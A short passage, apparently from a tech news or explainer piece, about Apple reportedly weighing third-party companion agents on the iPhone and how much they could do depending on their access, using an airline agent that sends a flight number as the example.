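Apple has reportedly discussed this idea internally but has not announced it, and may drop it. How much it would matter for phone agents depends on what a companion could access. An airline's agent that worked only with the airline's own app could supply the flight number but would still need Siri to send it. An agent that could also act in the messaging app would be the first that an ordinary iPhone owner could install to do the whole errand.
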